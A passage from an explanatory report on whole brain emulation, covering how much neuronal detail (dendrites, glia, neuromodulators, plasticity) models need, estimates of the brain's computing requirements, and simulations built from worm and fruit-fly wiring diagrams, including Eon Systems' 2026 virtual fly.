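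Most of the complexity came from the NMDA receptor, which responds to the transmitter glutamate. It passes much more current when the membrane around it is already active, so the effect of one synapse depends on whether its neighbours are active. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, which lets the branch combine inputs that arrive at different times. The network needed five to eight layers, but only one hidden layer when the researchers removed the NMDA receptors and retrained it, according to a summary of the published study by their own centre at the Hebrew University (ELSC, 2021). Beniaguev, Segev and London had reported the same contrast in the first version of their preprint, where one hidden layer was enough for a cell with only AMPA receptors, which also respond to glutamate, and inhibitory GABA receptors.

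Seven layers isn't a fixed property of the neuron. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the original network performed nearly as well with four. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* also reproduced the effects of NMDA receptors with a different kind of network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks of every depth tested imitated a human neuron model less accurately than a rat one. The human cell has a larger, more complex tree of branches, and its NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage.

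These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a cortical neuron just adds up its inputs. *ELSC's In the Spotlight* equates the imitation to roughly 600 to 900 of the simple units in a classical artificial network, but adds that it is still an open question how much of this capacity the brain uses. A neuron could be capable of complicated computations that it rarely performs.

A great deal of the detail inside a neuron can evidently be left out without much effect on its output. The successful imitation predicts the spikes well even though it has no ion channels, branches or proteins. In a comparison that Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce, a model by Izhikevich with only two variables shows 21 features of how neurons fire, against 19 for the standard Hodgkin–Huxley model of ion channels. This comparison covers only the body of the cell, not its branches.

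But the pyramidal neuron study can't show that molecules are unimportant, because the artificial network imitated a level 5 model, not a living neuron. If some protein changes how a living neuron fires in a way that the model doesn't include, the network couldn't have learned it. The experiment also required the detailed model, so imitation may reduce the computation an emulation needs without reducing what researchers have to find out about the cell. This fits the roadmap's suggestion that the first emulations may need finer detail than later ones, whose builders will have learned what they can omit.

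### Dendrites, gap junctions, glia and neuromodulators

Much of what a point neuron leaves out happens in the dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes calcium channels that make some dendrites respond most strongly to moderate input and less to strong input. Such a dendrite can respond to either of two signals alone but not to both together. A unit that only adds excitatory inputs can't do this, because more excitation never makes it less likely to fire.

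Replacing every neuron with one point neuron would lose the processing that dendrites do, but a model can represent that processing without tracking every ion channel. Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, argues that even an insect emulation will need realistic dendritic processing as well as accurate wiring. He cites a model by Ujfalussy and colleagues that divides the dendrites into a hierarchy of simple units, each of which sums its inputs and then transforms the total. Once fitted to data from a detailed model, this simpler model behaved very much like the detailed one.

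Gap junctions are channels that join two cells directly and let electrical current flow between them without a chemical messenger. They can help groups of neurons synchronize their firing, so a model without them may get the timing of a rhythm wrong even if it includes every chemical synapse. Adding a gap junction to a multicompartment model is easy, since it needs only another term like the one that links neighbouring segments. Finding the junctions and measuring how much current they carry is harder.

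Glia, the brain's other main group of cells, insulate nerve fibres, which speeds up signals, and regulate the chemical surroundings of synapses. If they did nothing else, an emulation could replace them with a few fixed quantities, such as a conduction speed for each fibre. But glia also produce waves of calcium and release transmitters that excite or inhibit nearby neurons. If that signalling carries detailed information, leaving it out would remove part of the brain's computation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that including it would increase storage at least tenfold, although glial signals need less frequent updates because they take seconds. They rate glia only as "possible" requirements.

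*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) says that an emulation would probably have to include all the interactions of neuromodulators. Researchers at the time knew of about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, and the roadmap predicted that they would find dozens more. A map of the brain's wiring doesn't show where these chemicals act. In simulations, dopamine from a single release can reach receptors up to 20 micrometres away, well beyond the synapse it came from.

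A model that omits neuromodulation in effect holds chemicals such as dopamine at a constant level. It might still recognise a picture but be unable to become alert or drowsy, or to switch a circuit into a different pattern of activity. The loss is greater in a model that learns, because these chemicals help determine which connections change. Zanichelli and colleagues say that most models still leave neuromodulation out, and that existing sensors can track only a small fraction of the hundreds of signals involved.

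### Frozen models and models that learn

Of all the disputed ingredients, plasticity makes the biggest difference to what an emulation can do. It helps to divide the brain's state into fast activity *v*, such as voltages and spikes, and slowly changing connections *w*. With *I* for input and *m* for neuromodulators, a brain that learns needs two rules:

v(t+1) = f(I, v(t), w(t))
w(t+1) = h(v(t), w(t), m(t))

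A frozen model has a rule for how activity changes but none for how connections change, so its connections stay as the scan found them. In simple models, builders can treat the two rules separately because connections change much more slowly than activity. This is harder in realistic models, where voltage, calcium and synaptic strength all affect one another.

A frozen model could still use old memories stored in its connections, and it could hold a few items in mind if working memory consists of ongoing activity, as many neuroscientists think. It might follow a sentence to the end or solve a short puzzle, but it would retain nothing new once the activity died away. Sandberg and Bostrom compare an emulation without synaptic change to a severely confused person with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories. If anything, the model would be more impaired, because people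 with this condition can often still learn new skills through practice. They can do so because other parts of their brains keep changing, whereas none of a frozen model's connections would change.

Plasticity covers several processes, and omitting them has different costs:

- Repeated firing temporarily strengthens or weakens a synapse. This helps with hearing and the control of movement, among other things, and a model usually needs only one to three extra variables per synapse to include it.
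- Long-term changes in synaptic strength develop over minutes to hours. Without them, the model can't keep new facts or improve with practice.
- Some synapses appear and vanish within hours or days, and dendrites grow and retract over months. A model with fixed wiring could adjust the connections it has but never form new ones.
- New neurons form in a few regions of the adult brain and take more than a week to matter. An emulation meant to run for only a few days could probably ignore them.

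The best-known rules for long-term change are simple. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse grows stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. A common formula is:

Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ) if Δt > 0,  Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ) if Δt < 0

Here Δt is the time from the sending neuron's spike to the receiving neuron's, τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap grows, and the constants *A₊* and *A₋* set the size of the change. The order of two spikes can matter to within 5 milliseconds. A model with slightly mistimed spikes might therefore produce acceptable behaviour at first while strengthening connections that it should weaken.

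Simple rules can produce learning. Collins describes a rough model of part of a desert ant's brain that used two-variable neurons and a spike-timing rule. After researchers trained it on images from a route through a virtual environment, it could choose the right directions along that route. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to borrow the brain's principles, but it is weak evidence about human learning, which includes acquiring a language and remembering a single event for decades.

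Nobody knows how much chemistry a faithful learning rule needs. Researchers have linked about 200 kinds of molecule to synaptic plasticity, and some models of a synapse track more than 30 substances. Sandberg and Bostrom think that one number per synapse is very likely too little and that a few would cover most observed effects. Much of the chemistry may be redundant ways of doing a few basic jobs, such as starting a change and maintaining it. But lasting changes also require changes in gene expression, which belongs to level 7. So an emulation might need only level 4 or 5 to behave correctly for a minute, but a finer level to keep learning correctly for a year.

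If a learning rule left a synapse 0.1 percent too strong every hour and nothing corrected the error, the synapse would double in strength in about a month. Models with frozen connections avoid this problem, so they are easier to build and test, but they can't be used to check whether the learning rule is right. The plasticity scale that Zanichelli and colleagues use runs from completely static connections to full growth and pruning. Gathering data on growth and pruning is a separate problem from scanning a brain once.

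### A particular person or a general intelligence

A generic human-like mind doesn't need anyone's memories, so it could tolerate errors in synaptic strength that would ruin a copy of a person, as long as its learning rules worked. It could also tolerate many errors in neuromodulation. For example, a slight error in how the model responds to dopamine might make an emulated person noticeably more impulsive than the original, but not necessarily worse at mathematics.

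Some details don't matter much even for a copy. A scan would probably miss the brain's activity at the moment of scanning, and so lose whatever the person was thinking about. Sandberg and Bostrom expect this to cause amnesia for the period just before the scan. People have recovered from comas, and from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity temporarily ceased, so a person's identity evidently doesn't depend on unbroken activity.

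Learning can also make up for missing data. The spinal cord contains circuits that help with standing and walking, and they change with experience. Builders might attach a standard cord instead of scanning each person's, and let the brain and cord adapt to each other. According to the roadmap, this could take months of subjective time, during which the simulated body would be more or less paralysed. An emulation that could not learn would need an accurate copy of the original cord.

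An emulation could resemble a particular person without being generally intelligent. If its connections were fixed, it might sound exactly like the person for a few minutes but be unable to learn a new colleague's name. It could keep notes, but it would have to start again from them each time, and reading about a skill is a poor substitute for practising it. Language models do a wide range of intellectual work even though their connections usually stay fixed during use. However, they can consult very long texts as they work, while a person can keep only a few things in mind at once. An emulated human brain without plasticity would have the person's small working memory and no way to turn its contents into lasting knowledge.

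Someone who wants only a general intelligence could try replacing the brain's learning rule with a more convenient one. This is easiest for a network that starts from scratch. A scanned adult brain's wiring developed under the original rule, and a new rule might gradually destroy the skills the brain had already learned.

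## How much computing power does each level of detail need?

Researchers usually compare brains with computers in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition, multiplication or similar step. Estimates for the human brain range from about 10^12 to 10^43 FLOP/s. Much of this spread arises because some researchers estimate the computing power needed to simulate the brain's parts, while others estimate what is needed to perform the same tasks as the brain.

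### Counting synapses

In 1997 Bostrom multiplied four round numbers:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

He rounded this to 10^17 operations per second, in effect treating each bit that crosses a synapse as one operation. He thought the true figure could not be much higher but might be much lower. Timing signals to the nearest millisecond instead of the nearest ten milliseconds would multiply the total by ten, but he did not make this adjustment because he suspected that his other numbers were too high.

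Bostrom's firing rate of 100 signals per second was certainly too high. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses an average of 0.1 to 1. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but few do so for long, partly because firing takes energy. Lennie (2003) calculated that if cortical neurons averaged just 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. At one signal per second, Bostrom's product falls to 2.5 × 10^15.

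Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at them every second. Handling a spike takes at least one operation, which adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. He allows up to 100 operations in case the model has to follow how each signal rises and fades, or include some of the randomness in real synapses. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He guesses that learning would fit within the same range, though he counts it among his largest uncertainties.

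Kurzweil's 2005 estimate was higher. He assumed 10^14 connections that could each reset in five milliseconds, or roughly 10^16 synaptic events per second. According to Rathi (2022) in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Kurzweil then allowed 1,000 calculations per event to account for how inputs interact within dendrites, which gave 10^19 calculations per second. But the reset time sets a synapse's maximum rate, not its average rate, so this estimate is also probably too high for a program that does no work on silent synapses.

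### The cost of the neurons themselves

Neurons are thousands of times rarer than synapses, so it might seem safe to ignore them. However, many programs update every neuron at every time step, whether or not it fires. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute gives a formula for the cost of simulating one second:

cost = u·N/Δt + s·F·N·p

Here *N* is the number of neurons, Δt the time step, *F* the firing rate and *p* the number of synapses per neuron. The computation needed to update a neuron once is *u*, and the computation needed to deliver one spike to one synapse is *s*. If each neuron fires once per second and has 10,000 synapses, a simulation with steps of 0.1 milliseconds requires 10,000 updates and 10,000 deliveries per neuron for each simulated second. An update usually takes more computation than a delivery, so the choice of neuron model can determine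 the total computation.

Carlsmith estimates this part of the computation for 10^11 neurons. Izhikevich's two-variable model takes 13 operations per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of ion channels, without any branches, takes 1,200, or about 10^17 FLOP/s. The artificial network that Beniaguev, Segev and London trained to imitate a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron takes about 10 million, or about 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith very tentatively suggests 10^24 FLOP/s for the detailed model itself. His best guess is that even the branchless Hodgkin–Huxley model takes more computing power than the brain's abilities require.

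### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, started from the retina, whose job engineers could already do with computers, rather than from a count of synapses. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling differences in light in one small patch of the image. He estimated that the retina produces ten images per second, each with a million detections of edges or motion. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection.

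- One image takes 1,000,000 × 100 = 10^8 instructions.
- Ten images per second take 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it would take 10^9 × 10^5 = 10^14 instructions per second.

This leaves only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's neurons. Moravec says this is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He has in mind efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons.

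Functional modelling could reduce the computing power needed from 10^17 to 10^14. Bostrom considers this reduction plausible because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the brain's noise, and one piece of code could model the whole group. But the first brain model won't benefit from it if people need that model to learn what each group does.

But part of the gap doesn't depend on understanding what groups of neurons do. At the corrected firing rate of one signal per second, counting synapses gives 2.5 × 10^15, only 25 times Moravec's figure. So an emulator might get most of the thousandfold saving just by skipping silent synapses.

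### How far can the retina be trusted?

Moravec's last step is the weakest. He scales up from the retina to the brain by volume, a factor of 100,000. But by his own figures the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons, 100 billion compared with 100 million, so scaling by neurons would give 10^12. Volume may be the better measure because it includes the wiring between neurons, and cortical neurons have a lot of it, but the choice changes the answer by a factor of 100. Ralph Merkle made a similar calculation in 1989 and gave a range of 10^12 to 10^14.

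The retina may not be typical of the brain either. Bostrom thinks this makes Moravec's figure too high, if anything. Finding edges is a basic task, so evolution has probably made the retina more efficient than the areas that handle abstract thought. On the other hand, signals pass through the retina almost entirely in one direction, while areas of the cortex constantly exchange signals and change with experience. A method that works for the retina could therefore badly underestimate the computing power needed for the cortex.

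Estimates from other parts of the brain come out fairly close. Carlsmith lists two that Kurzweil used. Scaling up a working model of how people locate sounds gives 10^14, and scaling up a simulation of part of the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, gives 10^15. Eric Drexler compared the brain with AI systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text, and concluded in 2019 that 10^15 was probably enough. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because such comparisons are limited to tasks that machines already do, and those may need less computing power than the rest. Kurzweil allowed a margin and settled on 10^16 for a machine that matches the function of every region.

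The retina does more than detect edges. Some linked cells in the mouse retina mark the front edge of a moving object at nearly the same place whatever its speed, so they must compensate for the delay in their own signals. Some artificial networks that predict the retina's output need at least 10 million FLOP/s per cell, compared with 1,000 instructions per second for each output fibre in Moravec's estimate. If each of the retina's million output cells needed 10 million FLOP/s, the whole retina would need 10^13 FLOP/s, and scaling by volume would bring the brain to 10^18 FLOP/s.

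Carlsmith gives these networks little weight because their designers aimed for accuracy rather than efficiency, and much simpler models predict nearly as well. In a 2016 talk, the neuroscientist Markus Meister reported a simple model whose predictions had an 80 percent correlation with retinal cells' responses to a film. The cells' responses to repeated showings had only an 85 to 90 percent correlation with each other. Moravec's estimate of 10^9 for the retina is probably too low, but perhaps not by a factor of 10,000.

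### The price of finer detail

The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap estimates the computing power needed for most of its eleven levels of detail. Modelling the average activity of populations of neurons would take 10^15 FLOP/s, spiking networks 10^18, electrophysiology 10^22 and the metabolome 10^25. Tracking every molecule would take 10^43. AI Impacts (2015), a project that collects evidence for AI forecasts, highlights the estimates for spiking networks, electrophysiology and the metabolome, the levels that the workshop favoured.

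These figures are very rough, and some of the arithmetic behind them is wrong. For spiking networks, the roadmap assumes 10^15 connections, 10 operations per connection and 1,000 steps per second. As Carlsmith points out, these multiply to 10^19, not 10^18. For electrophysiology, the roadmap assumes 1,000 operations per millisecond for each of 10^15 compartments. That comes to 10^21 operations per second, but the roadmap gives 10^22 because it multiplies by 10,000 time steps instead of 1,000 milliseconds.

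Real simulations provide a partial check. In 2006 researchers simulated 22 million neurons, each with six compartments, on a supercomputer with a nominal speed of 11.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. One second of activity took 5,942 seconds to simulate, so running in real time would have required about 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s per neuron, or 3 × 10^20 for 10^11 neurons. The Blue Brain project in Switzerland planned to run 10,000 detailed neurons in real time on a machine with 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which scales to about 2 × 10^20 for the same number of neurons. (In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom gave 2 × 10^19 for the entire brain, but that is enough for only 10 billion neurons.) A detailed electrical model therefore probably needs roughly 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP/s, unless its builders find shortcuts.

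### Limits from energy and communication

Another kind of estimate starts from the brain's power consumption, which is about 20 watts. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. Sandberg calculated in 2016 that the brain could therefore perform at most about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second.

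This limit applies to the brain's own computing, not to the computing power needed to simulate its chemistry. A computer that followed every molecule would do an enormous amount of arithmetic on details that don't affect thought. So the roadmap's figures of 10^25 and above are estimates of the computing power needed to copy the brain without knowing which details to leave out, not of how much the brain itself computes.

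Another method starts from how quickly the brain moves information between its parts. AI Impacts estimated this rate, then assumed that brains have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as computers, and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. There is no strong reason to expect the two ratios to match, and Carlsmith mentions the method mainly to encourage more work on it.

| Method | Source | Basis | Operations per second |
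|---|---|---|---|
| Counting synapses | Bostrom | 100 signals per second, 5 bits each | 10^17 |
| Counting synapses | Carlsmith | 0.1 to 1 spike per second, 1 to 100 operations each | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Counting synapses | Kurzweil, reported by Rathi | 10^16 events per second, 1,000 calculations each | 10^19 |
| Matching function | Moravec | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 |
| Matching function | Kurzweil, reported by Rathi | All brain regions | 10^16 |
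| Simulating simple neurons | Carlsmith | Izhikevich or branchless Hodgkin–Huxley model, neurons only | 10^15 or 10^17 |
| Simulating a spiking network | Future of Humanity Institute | 10^15 connections | 10^18 (10^19 when recalculated) |
| Simulating multicompartment neurons | Future of Humanity Institute | 10^15 compartments | 10^22 (10^21 when recalculated) |
| Simulating cell chemistry | Future of Humanity Institute | 100 substances in each of 10^16 compartments | 10^25 |
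| Energy limit | Sandberg, reported by Carlsmith | 20 watts and Landauer's principle | At most 2 × 10^22 |
| Communication | AI Impacts, reported by Carlsmith | Ratio of communication to arithmetic in computers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The units differ slightly, because Moravec counts instructions and Bostrom counts bits, but this hardly matters beside gaps of a thousand or more.

After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do everything the brain can do, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is necessary below 10 percent. He acknowledges that the experts weren't a representative sample and may have leaned towards low numbers. He isn't trying to find the smallest computer that would work. He compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the only existing bridge,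 which may show that 100,000 bricks are enough but not whether a cleverer design could use 10,000.

His range seems reasonable for general intelligence. For a faithful emulation, planning for 10^18 to 10^22 would be wiser, since early emulations may need extra detail.

### Memory and moving data

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main hardware bottlenecks in simulating brains at the scale of mammals are now memory capacity and the speed at which processors can exchange data, rather than arithmetic.

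Bostrom expected processing speed to limit a computer long before memory did, because he assumed that a synapse handles 100 signals per second and stores about one byte. If a synapse handles only one signal per second, the processor has a hundred times less to do, but the memory requirement stays the same because a synapse takes up memory whether or not a signal arrives.

A synapse may also need more than a byte. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap assumes ten times as many synapses and eight bytes for each, half of them to record what the synapse connects to. That comes to 8,000 terabytes for a spiking network. The roadmap estimates 10,000 terabytes for modelling electrophysiology and a million terabytes for modelling the cell's chemistry.

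Besides storing the numbers, the computer has to move them from memory to the processor. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second but can read only 4 × 10^12 bytes per second from its memory, which is roughly the balance in AI chips of the mid-2020s. If each spike requires eight bytes and one addition, the chip can deliver 5 × 10^11 spikes per second, using 0.05 percent of its capacity for arithmetic. Conventional neural networks suit these chips much better, because a program can load a connection's strength once and use it on many inputs. The brain doesn't need to fetch connection strengths, because each synapse both stores its strength and applies it.

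At 100 gigabytes per chip, the spiking network's 8,000 terabytes would fill 80,000 chips. Neurons on different chips would have to exchange spikes, and a real-time simulation with one-millisecond steps would have to coordinate all the chips 1,000 times per second. Programmers can reduce this traffic by sending only the time and origin of each spike and by bundling messages. One team used bundling and more efficient synapse updates to simulate 8 million simple neurons at a tenth of real-time speed on 4,096 processors.

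In 2005, Izhikevich simulated 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors. He didn't have enough memory to store the connections, so his program regenerated them whenever it needed them. One simulated second took 50 days. This method works only if a formula can generate the connections, so it is of little use for emulating a real brain, where the connections come from a scan and change with learning.

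Functional modelling would also reduce the memory needed, though perhaps by less than it reduces the computation. Bostrom expected that a program a thousand times faster would also need at least ten times less memory.

### Today's machines and the missing program

Judged on arithmetic speed alone, existing computers exceed most of these estimates. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion including development, performed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, reached about 1.7 × 10^18 in 2024. Those speeds are for high-precision arithmetic, but Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for synapses. The largest AI data centres of 2026 each contain well over 100,000 chips. Each chip can perform roughly 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so a whole data centre can perform at least 10^20.

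That is a million times Moravec's estimate and ten times Kurzweil's higher one. It is somewhat short of the 10^21 or 10^22 needed for multicompartment neurons, and far short of what chemical detail would need. A data centre of this size could also hold the roadmap's spiking network in memory, although moving data would probably keep the data centre well below its nominal speed.

A computer fast enough to match a brain still needs the right program. In 2020 a V100 graphics card cost about $10,000 and could perform 10^14 operations per second, Moravec's estimate for the human brain, but none of these cards ran a human-level mind. The card had at most 32 gigabytes of memory, about 3,000 times less than Moravec thought a brain needed, but even with enough memory, nobody would have known what program to run.

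Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites uses about 10^10 operations to classify an image but took about 10^19 to train. So a computer fast enough to run a human-level mind might be much too slow to train one.

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that computing power is of little help without the right program. By Carlsmith's figures, a branchless Hodgkin–Huxley model of its 302 neurons would need less than 10^9 FLOP/s, which a phone can supply. Researchers have had a map of the worm's wiring since 1986. Yet in 2020, Carlsmith wrote that nobody had simulated a worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

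## What have simulations built from wiring diagrams achieved?

The 1986 wiring diagram of *C. elegans* took 15 years to make. Researchers traced about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions by hand, from electron microscope pictures of five different worms. The pictures show little about what each synapse and neuron does with a signal. Modelers fill the gaps with other measurements, guesses or training, and the more they fill in, the harder it is to tell whether a successful model works because of its wiring.

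### Why 302 neurons have been so difficult

The missing measurements are unusually hard to get from a worm. Most of its neurons probably signal with smoothly varying voltages rather than spikes, so simple spiking models don't suit them. To measure a neuron's electrical behaviour directly, an experimenter has to cut through the outer layer of an immobilised worm, and can then record from only one or a few cells at a time. Microscopes can follow many more cells by using proteins that glow when a neuron is active, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once. One large study of moving worms captured fewer than two frames per second, for 16 minutes per animal.

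Critics of brain emulation often bring up the lack of a working worm simulation. Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report with Zanichelli, replies that a small animal can be harder to measure than a large one. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons attributes much of the difficulty to the worm's wriggling. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that no current algorithm can follow. This is a reasonable explanation of past failures, but it doesn't show that better recordings would have been enough to produce a working simulation.

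The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, an open collaboration that began in 2011. In *OpenWorm* (2014), Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues wrote that the project aimed to understand how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. A later overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, describes how the project connected a model of the nervous system to a model of a body moving through fluid or gel. The team had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so they estimated other values from related channels in other animals. The simulated neurons sent signals to the muscles, but the body sent no sensory signals back. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulated worm can crawl in a basic way but can't yet follow chemicals, seek out a comfortable temperature or learn, all of which real worms do.

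Lei Ma's team published BAAIWorm, another model of C. elegans, in December 2024. *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, a summary from Ma's own institute, the National Biomedical Imaging Center, describes a network of multicompartment neurons with synapses and gap junctions at particular places along their branches. The network drives a soft body with 96 muscles through a simulated fluid. The food concentration around the body affects the sensory neurons, so the model has the feedback that OpenWorm lacked.

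The team fitted much of this network by repeatedly adjusting the strengths and delays of the connections until the neurons' activity matched electrical properties measured in real worms. The simulated worm then moved in a realistic zigzag, and disturbing its synapses changed the way it moved. This is an advance on OpenWorm, but it covers only one kind of behaviour and uses simplified senses. Accounts also differ on how many neurons the model includes. Ma's institute says it simulates all 302, while other descriptions give 136. If the lower figure is right, BAAIWorm has 45 percent of the worm's neurons, half the share that Zanichelli and colleagues require before they call a model "whole brain".

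Realistic crawling doesn't show that a model works the way a worm does. A real worm switches between crawling forwards and backwards at irregular times. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* lists earlier models that reproduce this switching, some with built-in randomness and others that are chaotic but entirely deterministic. Silencing or activating particular neurons is a more demanding test, and fruit flies have turned out to be better subjects for it than worms.

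### A fly brain made of identical neurons

An adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons. Sebastian Seung and his colleagues in the FlyWire Consortium completed the first map of a female's brain in 2023, and Seung told the neuroscience news site The Transmitter that models built from such maps had started an entirely new field. With genetic tools, biologists can use light to switch many types of fly neuron on or off (optogenetics), which lets them check a model's predictions one cell type at a time.

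Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons as identical point neurons. They used the usual equation for the voltage *v*, with a synaptic input *g* that fades over time:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T,  dg/dt = −g / τ

The resting voltage *V₀* is −52 millivolts, and the neuron fires when *v* reaches −45. The time constants, *T* = 20 milliseconds and *τ* = 5 milliseconds, come from earlier studies of flies. When one neuron fires, *g* in each neuron it connects to jumps by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between them. The jump is positive or negative depending on the first neuron's likely transmitter, which a separate program predicted from the microscope images. By these equations, a single synapse raises a resting neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, so roughly 160 excitatory synapses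 must act together to make the neuron fire.

The 0.275 was the model's only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues didn't train the model, and all its neurons stay silent until someone stimulates part of the network.

The main test of the fly model was feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second activated MN9 in every run. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 responded in only 1 of 100 runs. The result therefore depended on the fly's actual wiring, not just on its mixture of strong and weak connections.

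They then compared the model with living flies. In the largest experiment, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of those did cause it. Of the 95 types for which it had predicted no movement, 4 caused some. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. However, guessing "no movement" every time would have scored 87 percent, since only 14 types caused movement. The model's more informative result is that it found 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm.

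Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of the model's predictions, and 91 percent agreed with experiment. Without the 106-type screen, 84 percent agreed, which is probably the better guide to how well the model does on questions whose answers are more evenly split.

Some of the successful predictions were new. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, though not strongly enough to stop a response to very sweet food, and experiments confirmed both findings. Biologists had thought these neurons attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. The model also did better than a prediction from direct connections alone would have. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 would activate it strongly,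 and recordings from flies confirmed this. The other group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect, at least in the model.

The model's failures point to what it leaves out. A type of inhibitory neuron called Phantom triggers feeding in real flies but not in the model. It probably works by silencing another inhibitory neuron, which has no effect in the model because all the neurons there are silent to begin with. The model also gave no role to another type, Usnea, that matters for feeding in real flies. The model doesn't include neuropeptides, small proteins that neurons release as signals. Disabling a gene that flies need to process neuropeptides, only in Usnea, had an effect similar to silencing the cells altogether.

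Shiu and colleagues tested a model of the whole brain, but only on feeding and grooming, two short paths from sensation to movement. Even the strongest sugar stimulation activated only 455 of the model's neurons, less than half a percent. They also warn that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

### Wiring plus a task

The fly's visual system has to be modelled differently, because many of its neurons don't spike and detecting motion depends on exact timing. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections. They assembled the wiring of a small patch from earlier reconstructions and repeated it across the field of view, which is reasonable because a fly's eye is highly regular.

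The researchers left 734 numbers for training to determine: a resting voltage and a time constant for each cell type, and a strength per synapse for each pair of connected types. Without the wiring map and the assumption that cells of one type behave alike, there would have been well over a million. They then trained the network by backpropagation to estimate motion in video clips. A small additional network converted the simulated fly neurons' activity into the estimate. It received only one instant of activity at a time and couldn't detect motion by itself, so the simulated neurons had to detect it.

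Training used no recordings from a fly's brain, so Lappalainen and colleagues could test the model independently against 26 earlier studies of real neurons. They trained 50 versions with the same wiring. Earlier experiments had shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light appearing or to light disappearing, and the typical prediction across the versions was right for all 32. The version that performed best on the video task got 30 right. The models also correctly predicted that the T4 and T5 cells, the fly's well-known motion detectors, are sensitive to the direction of movement.

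This is an impressive result for a network that was not trained on any neural data. But the training relied on a description of what the circuit does, which came from decades of research on fly vision. For most of a human brain, nobody could describe what each circuit does precisely enough to train a network on it.

### The "uploaded" fly of March 2026

In early March 2026 a video posted by Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, spread rapidly on X. It showed a virtual fly walking through a sandpit, stopping to clean itself and then eating, beside a display of flickering neurons. A couple of days later Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, posted that they had uploaded a fruit fly. Millions of people saw the claims.

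Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly*, published on 10 March 2026, describes the project as an integration of existing parts. The brain was the model by Shiu and colleagues, with the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues attached. The body was NeuroMechFly, an 87-joint physical simulation that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a fly.

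The system runs in steps of 15 milliseconds. Contact with food or virtual dust activates the corresponding sensory neurons, and activity spreads through the brain model. The program then reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. One type sets the walking speed, two control steering and others start grooming, while activity in MN9 represents feeding. The body moves, its surroundings change, and the cycle repeats.

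Several features make the fly less remarkable than the video suggested, and Eon Systems described all of them openly:

- The brain model doesn't coordinate the legs. Separate controllers do that, and their developers had trained them to imitate the movements of real flies.
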